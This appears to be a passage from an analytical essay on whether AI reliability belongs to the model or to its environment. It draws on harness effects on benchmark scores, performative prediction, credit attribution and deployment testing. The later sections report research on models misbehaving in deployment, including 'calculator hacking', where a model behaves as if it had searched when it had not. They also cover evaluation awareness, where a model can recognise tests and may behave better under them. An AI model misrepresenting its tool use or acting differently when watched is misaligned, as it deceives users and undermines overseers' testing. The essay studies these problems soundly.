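Safety also depends on the environment, even for a single correct answer. Suppose a model mistakes SARS for Covid. Its positive results include 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient in one hospital, and 100 Covid patients and 40 SARS patients in another. Vandenburgh suggests that a possible error counts as close when its probability, given the model's answer, is above some threshold. The probability that a patient with a positive result has SARS is about 1% in the first hospital and 29% in the second. A doctor in the first hospital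 could therefore know that her patient has Covid, while a doctor in the second could not, even if their patients had identical scans and both diagnoses were correct. On this account, knowledge depends on the environment at least as much as a success rate does.

The argument has a weakness in its idea of closeness. If a possible error is close only when it is probable enough, a shortcut that fails once in 10,000 patients could count as safe, and requiring the right reasons would mostly mean requiring few errors. If closeness means similarity instead, safety does require more than reliability, but someone has to judge which situations are similar. Vandenburgh accepts that no simple formula measures this similarity for images. For example, moving a patient a few centimetres can change nearly every pixel while hardly changing the situation.

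Grote and colleagues describe a less demanding proposal by Stefan Buijsman, which requires a process to be reliable across a local range of similar circumstances. The range must be large enough that a correct answer within it is not an accident, but it need not include every circumstance the model might encounter. The proposal allows some errors within the range, although someone still has to decide how far the range extends.

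How much either condition matters to a hospital depends on what its doctors do with the model's output. Vandenburgh's argument is about accepting that output without further inquiry. A doctor who orders a laboratory test after every positive X-ray is inquiring further. The test can show whether the patient has Covid even if the model used a shortcut, but it won't help patients the model wrongly cleared.

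## Where the system ends and whether the credit can be divided

Suppose a model reads X-rays, and a doctor orders a laboratory test after every positive result. She reduces the number of wrong diagnoses without changing the model. This makes the system more reliable only if she counts as part of it. If she is part of the environment, the system is the same as before, and its mistakes do less damage. People must draw a line between a system and its environment before they can say which one the reliability belongs to, and they can draw it in different places.

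### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. Scores compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games.

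On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the harnesses differed. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and replaced older material in long conversations with a summary.

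The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of reasoning setting changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by about three in the other. How much extra reasoning helps Astra at these games therefore depends on the harness. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

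OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI's engineers retained its reasoning and turned on compaction (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026). The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness caused a distribution shift by testing the model in conditions unlike its training. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

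The scores fit two descriptions of the system. If the system is the model alone, it performed very differently in two environments, as we would expect on the relational view. If the system includes the harness, then two systems played the same games, and each could have its own intrinsic level of performance. We can't remove the harness entirely, because a model needs some software to show it the board and carry out its moves.

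Gaps like Astra's also occur in ordinary work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. The paper criticises treating a single score as a fact about the model when comparing models, about the benchmark when tracking progress, and about the agent when deciding whether to deploy it. Mixing harnesses also causes errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

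Most of what suits a system to its environment can be in the harness, the software around the model. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% in a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one, where the harness's strategies did not transfer. A buyer who saw only the first score might credit the model with knowledge that programmers had put in the harness.

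### Dependable agents in restricted surroundings

Companies that deploy agents use this freedom to change where the system ends. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do it. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, starting with their own contacts and then widening the search. They also received 306 valid responses to a 47-question online survey and focused on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some percentages come from far fewer answers.

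The teams considered reliability their main difficulty, but Pan and colleagues explain that they could still deploy agents because they restricted what the agents could encounter and do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave their agents a fixed workflow. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the software. Other teams let agents write code only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where checks run before anything reaches customers.

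Restrictions like these can make a task much more likely to succeed. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently, and one bad step ruins the whole task. A 50-step task then succeeds 36% of the time. If a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps, and finds and repairs 90% of the faulty stretches, the same task succeeds 91% of the time, although the agent makes as many mistakes per step as before.

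The study can't show how large the benefit is in practice, because it includes no failure rates and no comparison with similar agents that had more freedom. Most respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks, and the models date from 2025. But the study does describe teams whose systems would have become worse if they had switched to a better model. They kept old models running because newer ones broke the prompts and workflows built around the old ones.

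Makers of self-driving vehicles apply this strategy by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. This domain resembles the declared set S in a supplier's guarantee, except that the vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave the domain, and then hand over control or stop safely. Suppose a driverless taxi has a serious failure on 0.01% of trips in dry weather and 0.5% of trips in rain, and one trip in ten is in rain. Its overall failure rate is 0.059%. If the company suspends the service whenever it rains, the rate falls to 0.01%, but one customer in ten has to travel some other way.

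McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers have long assessed products in their context of use, and they give the operational design domain as an example. The same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, and in a factory, where the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff. Some standards allow engineers to analyse a component without knowing where it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. They describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in several other arrangements. Analysing the motor out of context meant analysing every arrangement, which was more work than analysing one actual car.

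Each of these measures brings more of the surroundings under the designers' control. If we count the reviewer, the permissions and the list of permitted roads as part of the system, less remains outside it that could change its success rate. If we counted everything, including patients and passengers, reliability would be intrinsic to the system, but only trivially, because nobody could then move the system anywhere else. The success rate would therefore not help the buyer who wanted a figure that would still hold in another department.

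### Is safety a property of the model?

A dispute about safety turned on where to draw the same line. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later helped develop the twelve measures of agents' behaviour, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. Their main argument concerns deliberate misuse, and runs roughly as follows:

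1. Whether an output is harmful often depends on facts outside it. A phishing email can be an ordinary email whose link leads to a malicious page.
2. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to reveal those facts to it.
3. So the model can't distinguish harmful requests of this kind from harmless ones, and could block them only by refusing the harmless ones too, such as requests for marketing emails.
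4. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also don't think training models to refuse requests is useless.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it. He considers blanket statements that rule out one of these levels unhelpful. This is sensible advice about where to intervene, but it doesn't establish where safety is located, and the two places can differ. For example, a city may reduce road deaths most cheaply by requiring better brakes, even though the number of deaths also depends on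 the roads and the drivers.

Only part of the argument about misuse applies to reliability. That argument depends on a user who hides the context, whereas a doctor who asks a model for a dose wants the right answer and has every reason to mention the patient's weight. If she forgets, the model can prompt her for it. An incorrect election date is incorrect regardless of who asks for it or why. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Their broader claim, that one has to name a context first, does apply to failure rates, but for the reason software engineers give, which is that a failure rate is an average over some pattern of use.

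O'Keefe's point about interventions is easier to apply here. Suppose developers improve model A so that it is right on 70% of rare scans instead of 60%. They change only the model, and every clinic benefits, but not equally. A's accuracy rises by one percentage point in clinic 1, where 10% of scans are rare, and by eight points in clinic 2, where 80% are. Improving the model was the right repair, but the gain in reliability still depended on how many of a clinic's scans were rare.

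### Models that change their own cases

So far the environment has been something a system enters. But deploying a model can change which cases it receives, so that the distribution P depends on the model f. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this performative prediction, in a paper of the same title. The expected error of a deployed model is then

R(f, P_f),

where P_f is the distribution of cases that results from deploying f.

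Suppose that after clinic 1 installs model A, doctors elsewhere hear how accurate it is and start sending their difficult patients there, so the clinic's share of common cases falls from 90% to 50%. Suppose also that model B would attract no such referrals.

| | Cases that arrive when the clinic uses A | Cases that arrive when the clinic uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy of B | 80% | 80% |

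If the clinic uses B, A appears 11.5 points more accurate on its recent scans. If it switches to A, B appears 2.5 points more accurate on the new scans. A manager who always chose the model that did better on last year's scans could therefore switch back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best choice for the cases that result from its use, and neither A nor B is. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the cases that result from its own use. B is optimal here, with 80% accuracy against A's 77.5%, even though it would not beat A in any test on the clinic's original scans.

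Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. Let γ measure how strongly the loss curves around its lowest point, and let β limit how abruptly its slope can change. If

ε < γ/β,

a developer who keeps refitting the model to the latest data will converge on a stable model. Roughly, this works when the world responds weakly enough to changes in the model. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and parameters that can vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a choice between two fixed models.

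Deployment can also distort the record of whether a model was right. If a correct sepsis warning leads a nurse to act in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital may count the warning as a false alarm. The model will therefore look less reliable in the hospital's records as staff get better at responding to its warnings.

None of this refutes the dispositional view, since A's success rates on common and rare scans stay the same after the referrals begin. But it complicates the claim that reliability belongs to a system and an environment together, because we can't always describe the environment independently of the system. Some of clinic 1's patients, for example, are referred there because of A.

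### Who deserves the credit for 11.5 points?

Even if success depends on both a model and its environment, we might hope to say how much each contributes, such as by giving the model 60% of the credit. Psychologists who explain accuracy by the structure of the environment can sound as if they are dividing credit in this way.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known argument against dividing the credit in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which was about genes and environments. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can divide the credit by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argued that when the effect of one cause depends on another, there is no unique way to divide their joint effect into shares.

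For example, going from model B in clinic 2 (80%) to model A in clinic 1 (91.5%) gains 11.5 points. We can get there by changing the model first or the clinic first.

| Order of changes | Accuracy on the way | Due to the model | Due to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then clinic | 80% → 67% → 91.5% | −13 | +24.5 |
| Clinic, then model | 80% → 80% → 91.5% | +11.5 | 0 |
| Average of the two | | −0.75 | +12.25 |

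In one order, the new model does harm and the new clinic more than makes up for it. In the other, the new model produces the whole gain and the new clinic adds nothing. Both calculations are correct, and nothing about the models or the patients makes one order more natural than the other.

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares must add up to the total, players who contribute equally must get equal shares, a player who never adds anything must get nothing, and a player's share in two games combined must equal the sum of their shares in each. To anyone who accepts these conditions, Shapley may seem to have solved Lewontin's problem.

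The model's share of −0.75 is the average of A's 11.5-point advantage in clinic 1 and its 13-point disadvantage in clinic 2, so it doesn't mean that A is slightly worse than B in either clinic. The Shapley value therefore implicitly includes an operational profile that gives the clinics equal weight. If three quarters of the patients go to clinic 1 and we weight the differences accordingly, the model's contribution becomes 0.75 × 11.5 − 0.25 × 13 = +5.4 points, which leaves +6.1 for the clinic. The symmetry condition rules out such unequal weights. It is fair for players who have agreed to split a prize, but a regulator who cares about patients has no reason to treat a large clinic and a small one alike.

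Shapley values can still be useful as a convention, for example when two suppliers have to share a bonus and want a rule that neither can manipulate by choosing the order in which contributions are counted. They are of little use to someone choosing a model. Each clinic only needs to compare A and B on its own scans with everything else held fixed, which doesn't require dividing the credit.

### Percentages of variance

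Lewontin's target was a statistical method, the analysis of variance, which researchers now apply to agents. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They wrote the average score of model m in harness h on a given run as

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction γₘₕ is the effect specific to that pair, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Squaring each term and summing over all runs gives its share of the total variation. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter. No harness was best everywhere. Google's Gemma 4, for example, answered 77% of questions about long patient histories correctly in OpenAI's Codex harness and 49% in one called ZeroClaw,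 but on clinical calculations it scored slightly lower in Codex than in another harness, Hermes.

If we apply the same formula to models A and B, with the two clinics in place of harnesses, the model accounts for 0.2% of the variation, the clinic for 49.9% and the interaction for 49.9%. The model's share is tiny only because A's advantage in one clinic nearly cancels its disadvantage in the other.

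If we replace clinic 2 with one where 80% of the scans are common, so that A is right on 88% of them, the model's share of the variance rises to 94%. The models and clinic 1 haven't changed. A share of variance describes the particular set of models and environments chosen for comparison.

This helps explain why studies of agents seem to disagree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), Shi, Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses. The estimated effects of the models spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as those of the harnesses. Neither result contradicts the quarter that Wang and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues deliberately included leading models and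 very small ones, which widened the range between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analysed single attempts, so differences between tasks accounted for much of the variation, while Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before making any comparisons. All three studies would have found a much larger effect of the harness if they had run only GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved one model's score by as much as 26.7 percentage points on a set of 15 customer-service tasks, a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran one combination of model and harness with nothing changed, its score went from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. With so few tasks, some of the apparent effect of the harness may be variation between runs.

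Tracing one failure to its cause is often easier than dividing credit for a success rate between a model and its environment. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and practitioner records, and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. Shi and colleagues found four tasks in which the test clearly caused the failures, because the testing software never triggered the events its own checker required and every agent ran out of time whatever it did.

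Even a fully understood failure may not have a single cause. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study, two harnesses gave agents a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. Changing either copy to match the other would have prevented the crashes. The fault was the mismatch between the copies, so it would be pointless to ask what share of it belonged to the agent.

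### Why a model got worse

When a fixed model does worse in a new place, its developers can get a useful answer to a narrower question about how much of the drop comes from different inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and right answers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The method doesn't require dividing credit between the model and the environment, because the model stays the same and both parts of the drop concern the data.

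Suppose A moves from clinic 1 to a version of clinic 2 where some rare scans call for a different diagnosis than they would in clinic 1. A is still right on 95% of common scans, but on only 50% of rare ones. Its overall accuracy falls 32.5 points, from 91.5% to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%.

To separate the two causes, Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution S of inputs that are reasonably common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the old place and the new one, then

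s(x) is proportional to p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

An input that never occurs in one of the two places gets a weight of zero. For the two clinics, the shared mix is 64.8% common scans and 35.2% rare ones. The method goes from clinic 1 to this mix, and then from this mix to clinic 2.

| What changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1's mix of scans becomes the shared mix | 91.5% | 82.7% | 8.8 points |
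| The right answers become those of clinic 2 | 82.7% | 79.2% | 3.5 points |
| The shared mix becomes clinic 2's mix | 79.2% | 59.0% | 20.2 points |

So 29 of the 32.5 points come from different inputs and 3.5 from the changed relation. If most of the drop comes from inputs that were rare at clinic 1, developers should collect more examples of those inputs or send them to a different model, such as B. If it comes from the changed relation, they need new diagnoses from clinic 2 to refit the model, because more scans from clinic 1 won't help. Cai and colleagues used their method to suggest improvements to a model that predicts employment from census data, and to explain why some techniques for adapting models to new data had failed on satellite images.

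Lewontin's problem partly remains, because the figure of 3.5 depends on the choice of S. The changed relation would account for a loss of only one point with clinic 1's mix of scans, but eight with clinic 2's. Still, S has a justification that the order of changes in the Shapley calculation lacked, since we can observe how the right answers differ only for inputs that occur in both places. Whatever the mix, A loses ten points on rare scans in the new clinic and none on common ones.

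The answer depends on which features of the inputs the developer has recorded. Suppose the rare scans in clinic 2 came from a blurrier scanner, and any given image would have the same correct diagnosis in both clinics. A developer who recorded the type of scanner would see a change in the inputs. A developer who recorded only whether each scan was common or rare would see A do worse on the same kind of scan, and might pay for new diagnoses even though the clinic needed a new scanner.

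## Measuring reliability for a particular deployment

A clinic considering model A needs to know how often A will be wrong about the clinic's patients. It can estimate this without settling how much of A's success is due to the model and how much to the environment. Several methods are available, each relying on a different assumption about how the tested cases relate to future ones.

### Testing on cases from actual use

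The most direct method is to test the model on cases drawn at random from the place where people will use it. Clinic 2 could pick 400 of its recent scans at random, find the correct diagnosis for each, and run A on them. If A got 268 right, its estimated accuracy would be 67%, with a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Staff wouldn't need to know which scans are rare, because a random sample contains each kind in roughly the proportion the clinic sees.

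This method still assumes that next month's patients will be similar, and that using A won't change who arrives, as it did with the referrals to clinic 1. The sample must also be truly random. Scans that a specialist has already checked may be the easiest to use, but specialists tend to check the doubtful ones, so A would probably look worse than it is.

Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Many tests of AI systems serve the first purpose. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds hardest, so the learner's error rate in lessons is a poor guide to how often she will make mistakes on the way to work. A benchmark of difficult questions is similarly a poor guide to how often a system will fail in use.

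Better statistics alone won't make a benchmark an acceptance test. NIST has published methods for estimating two quantities from the same benchmark results, which ExecutiveGov explains: benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on a broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more useful to a buyer, but only if the buyer's own questions belong to that population.

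When people work with a model, the sample has to include them too. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women at breast screening to two human readers or to one human reader and an AI system. Initial results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the staff. The trial is good evidence about screening with one human reader and the AI, but a hospital that let the AI read scans alone couldn't rely on the trial's results.

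### Replaying real conversations

A new model has no users yet, but developers can test it on cases that an earlier model received. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. They used the share of replies with each kind to forecast how often the new model would misbehave that way after release.

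After each release, the researchers compared the forecasts with the rates in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that those tests measure.

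A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, was nearly as accurate as the simulation. The simulation was closer to the truth for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not better on average. It did best where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than the simpler forecast in 8 of those 11 cases. So the method is mainly useful for warning that rates of misbehaviour are about to change.

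The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The rates still differed from those in real use. Since the model and the traffic now matched the deployment, the testing software must have differed from the live service. Without that mismatch, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

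The sample also left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for them. The method reveals little about very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains volunteers' conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were rougher, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and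 hardly any involve an agent, so they are a reasonable sample of ordinary chat but a poor sample of work that few people gave to chatbots in 2023.

### Reweighting an existing test

Suppose clinic 2 has no diagnosed scans of its own but can get A's results on 1,000 scans from clinic 1. It can correct for the different mix of patients by giving each test case x the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of such cases in the test and q(x) is their share in clinic 2. To find q, staff only have to count common and rare scans. They don't need to know the right diagnoses.

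| | Test cases | Weight | Weighted cases | A's accuracy | Weighted correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.222 | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Rare | 100 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 800 | 60% | 480 |

The weighted correct answers add up to 670 out of 1,000, so the estimate for clinic 2 is 67%, which is right. But it depends heavily on the 100 rare scans, each of which counts 36 times as much as a common one. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the effective sample size:

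n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.222² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155.

The 1,000 scans therefore provide about as much information as 155 drawn at random from clinic 2, and the margin of error is about 7.4 points instead of 2.9. If the clinic can get correct diagnoses for 200 of its own scans, it will learn more from those, and it won't have to assume that A performs equally well on rare scans in both places.

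A tester who knows in advance that clinic 2 will use the results can test 900 rare scans and 100 common ones, then weight the results to match the clinic's mix. The margin of error is about 2.7 points, slightly smaller than for 1,000 scans drawn at random, because A's results vary more on rare scans and she has tested more of them. Zhao points out that this kind of weighting also lets debug tests count as evidence about reliability, provided the tester knows how likely each case was to be selected.

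Reweighting fails if some of the deployment's cases never occur in the test. Suppose 10% of the patients in clinic 2 have a metal implant that shows up on their scans, 20% have ordinary common scans and 70% have ordinary rare ones. If the test contained no implants, p(x) is zero for them, so no weight can correct for their absence. A might get all of the implant scans wrong or all of them right, so its accuracy in clinic 2 could be anywhere from 61% to 71%. Dropping the implants from the calculation gives 67.8%, but that assumes A is as accurate on them as on the other scans.

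It also fails if the relation between scans and diagnoses has changed. In the version of clinic 2 where some rare scans call for a different diagnosis, A's true accuracy is 59%, but the estimate stays at 67% because the weights depend only on how common each kind of scan is. A larger test from clinic 1 would only make clinic 2 more confident in the wrong figure.

### Letting users apply their own mix

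A supplier can publish the accuracy for each kind of scan with its margin of error. For the test of 1,000 scans, it would publish 95% for common scans, give or take 1.4 points, and 60% for rare ones, give or take 9.6 points. Any clinic that knows its own mix of common and rare scans can then calculate its overall accuracy, so the supplier doesn't have to do this for every clinic.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues organise their reliability results for language models in levels. A company that sells a model may want one reliability figure for all uses, a programmer may want the figure for coding, and someone who writes only Python may want the figure for Python. Each higher-level figure is the average of the figures below it, weighted by the user's own mix of tasks.

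Small groups make this harder. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of several hundred Python programming tasks but on only six of ten C++ tasks. The raw figure for C++ is 60%, but ten tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use results in one area to inform estimates for related areas. A simplified version of their method would count the Python results as 20 additional C++ tasks with 18 successes. The estimate for C++ becomes (6 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 80%. This is an improvement if the model is about as good at both languages. If it is bad at C++, the estimate will be too high until someone tests it on more C++ tasks.

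The groups must also separate cases on which the model's accuracy differs. Suppose A's "rare" scans include two diseases, and A is right about 80% of the time on one and 40% on the other. A test with equal numbers of each gives 60% for the group. A clinic whose rare scans all show the harder disease could apply the published figures correctly and expect 60% on those scans, but get about 40%.

### Planning for the worst mix

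A supplier who doesn't know its customers' mixes can report the lowest accuracy over a declared set of mixes. The set might consist of every mix in which no kind of scan is more than k times as common as it was in the test. Rare scans made up 10% of the test, so they could make up to 30% of a mix if k is 3, or 80% if k is 8.

| Limit k | Lowest accuracy if whole kinds of scan become more common | Lowest accuracy if any individual cases can |
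|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 67% | 32% |

The last column shows the lowest possible accuracy if we don't assume that A stays equally accurate within each kind of scan. A was wrong on 8.5% of the test, and in the worst case, the new clinic's extra patients are all like the ones A misread. With k at 3, the error rate could therefore reach 3 × 8.5% = 25.5%. This accuracy estimate is safer but much lower, and it falls to zero by the time k reaches 12. The worst-case figure is more useful if we know which kinds of scan A tends to misread and have reason to think that this won't change.

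The choice of k can also change which model a clinic should buy. B is right 80% of the time on any mix, so it has the better worst case if rare scans could be more than about 4.3 times as common as in the test. If a clinic set k at 8 to be safe, but its rare scans would never exceed 20% of the total, it would choose B and give up at least eight points of accuracy.

Worst-case estimates make the most sense when someone is trying to make the model fail. Zhao notes that attackers can adapt their inputs to a system's defences, so those inputs need not match average use. For a clinic, estimates across a realistic range of input mixes are usually a better guide.

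### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Most clinics have thousands of scans with no confirmed diagnosis. Estimating A's accuracy from these scans alone requires an assumption about how the new clinic differs from the old one.

To see why, compare the two versions of clinic 2, in which A's accuracy is 67% and 59%. The scans, A's answers and A's confidence are the same in both versions, and only the correct diagnoses differ. A method that uses only the scans and A's answers must therefore give the same estimate of A's accuracy for both, so it will be wrong by at least four percentage points in one of them. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022).

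They also proposed a method that often works in practice. Developers use labelled data from the old environment to choose a confidence level so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. They then estimate accuracy in the new environment as the share of cases above that same level. This relies on confidence being related to correctness in the same way in both environments. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, from the same year, describes a method based instead on how often pairs of models agree with each other on the old and new data. That method relies on the straight-line pattern that Miller and colleagues found, which does not hold for some changes of hospital.

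The pneumonia detector described earlier shows how much can depend on the assumption. It catches 90% of patients with pneumonia and raises false alarms for 10% of the others. Suppose a new hospital sees alarms for 10.8% of its patients. If a share π of them has pneumonia, then

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.108,

so π is 1%, which the hospital has learned without diagnosing anyone. But if its patients are at an earlier stage of the disease and the detector catches only half of them, the same alarm rate means that 2% have pneumonia. The detector would then miss 1% of all patients rather than 0.1%, which is ten times as many missed cases. The alarms alone can't reveal which is true, though checking a few hundred patients whom the detector cleared would help.

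### When a model can recognise a test

A test is also an environment, and a language model may behave differently there if it can tell it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure this evaluation awareness. Researchers can look for unprompted remarks by the model about being tested, or show it transcripts and ask which come from tests and which from real use.

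Williams and colleagues tried both with GPT-5.2. When asked directly, it classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Unprompted remarks were less common, occurring in 1.2% of one group of alignment tests, 26.8% of another, and 0.018% of real conversations.

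Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 2% of those it classifies as real (both rates are invented). If it classified 99% of tests correctly and mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate would be about 0.12% in testing and 1.9% in real use. The test score could therefore be accurate for the test but understate the failure rate in real use by a factor of about 16. A bigger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.12% more precisely, and reweighting the test cases wouldn't help much because hardly any of them look like ordinary use. The example assumes that the model makes this distinction during a task and acts on it, which a model that can identify tests when asked won't necessarily do.

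Tests built from real conversations reduce the problem. In the OpenAI simulations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use. Agents are harder to test this way, because the test has to imitate the files and websites they use. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate these tools and used a third as a judge to pick out the real transcript from a pair. With simple simulations, the judge picked the wrong transcript only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the right version of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

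Some tests will probably always be recognisable. The British case study points out that nobody currently uses models in many dangerous situations, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are. Developers can at least check for obvious signs that a model has noticed a test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use, except in a test of whether it could be talked into breaking its rules. Its developers accept that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so a low count doesn't prove that it was unaware.

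### When a claim expires

A claim based on past cases holds only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Zhao lists things that can change in a service built on a language model, including the model's weights, standing instructions, document retrieval, filters and request routing. He cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

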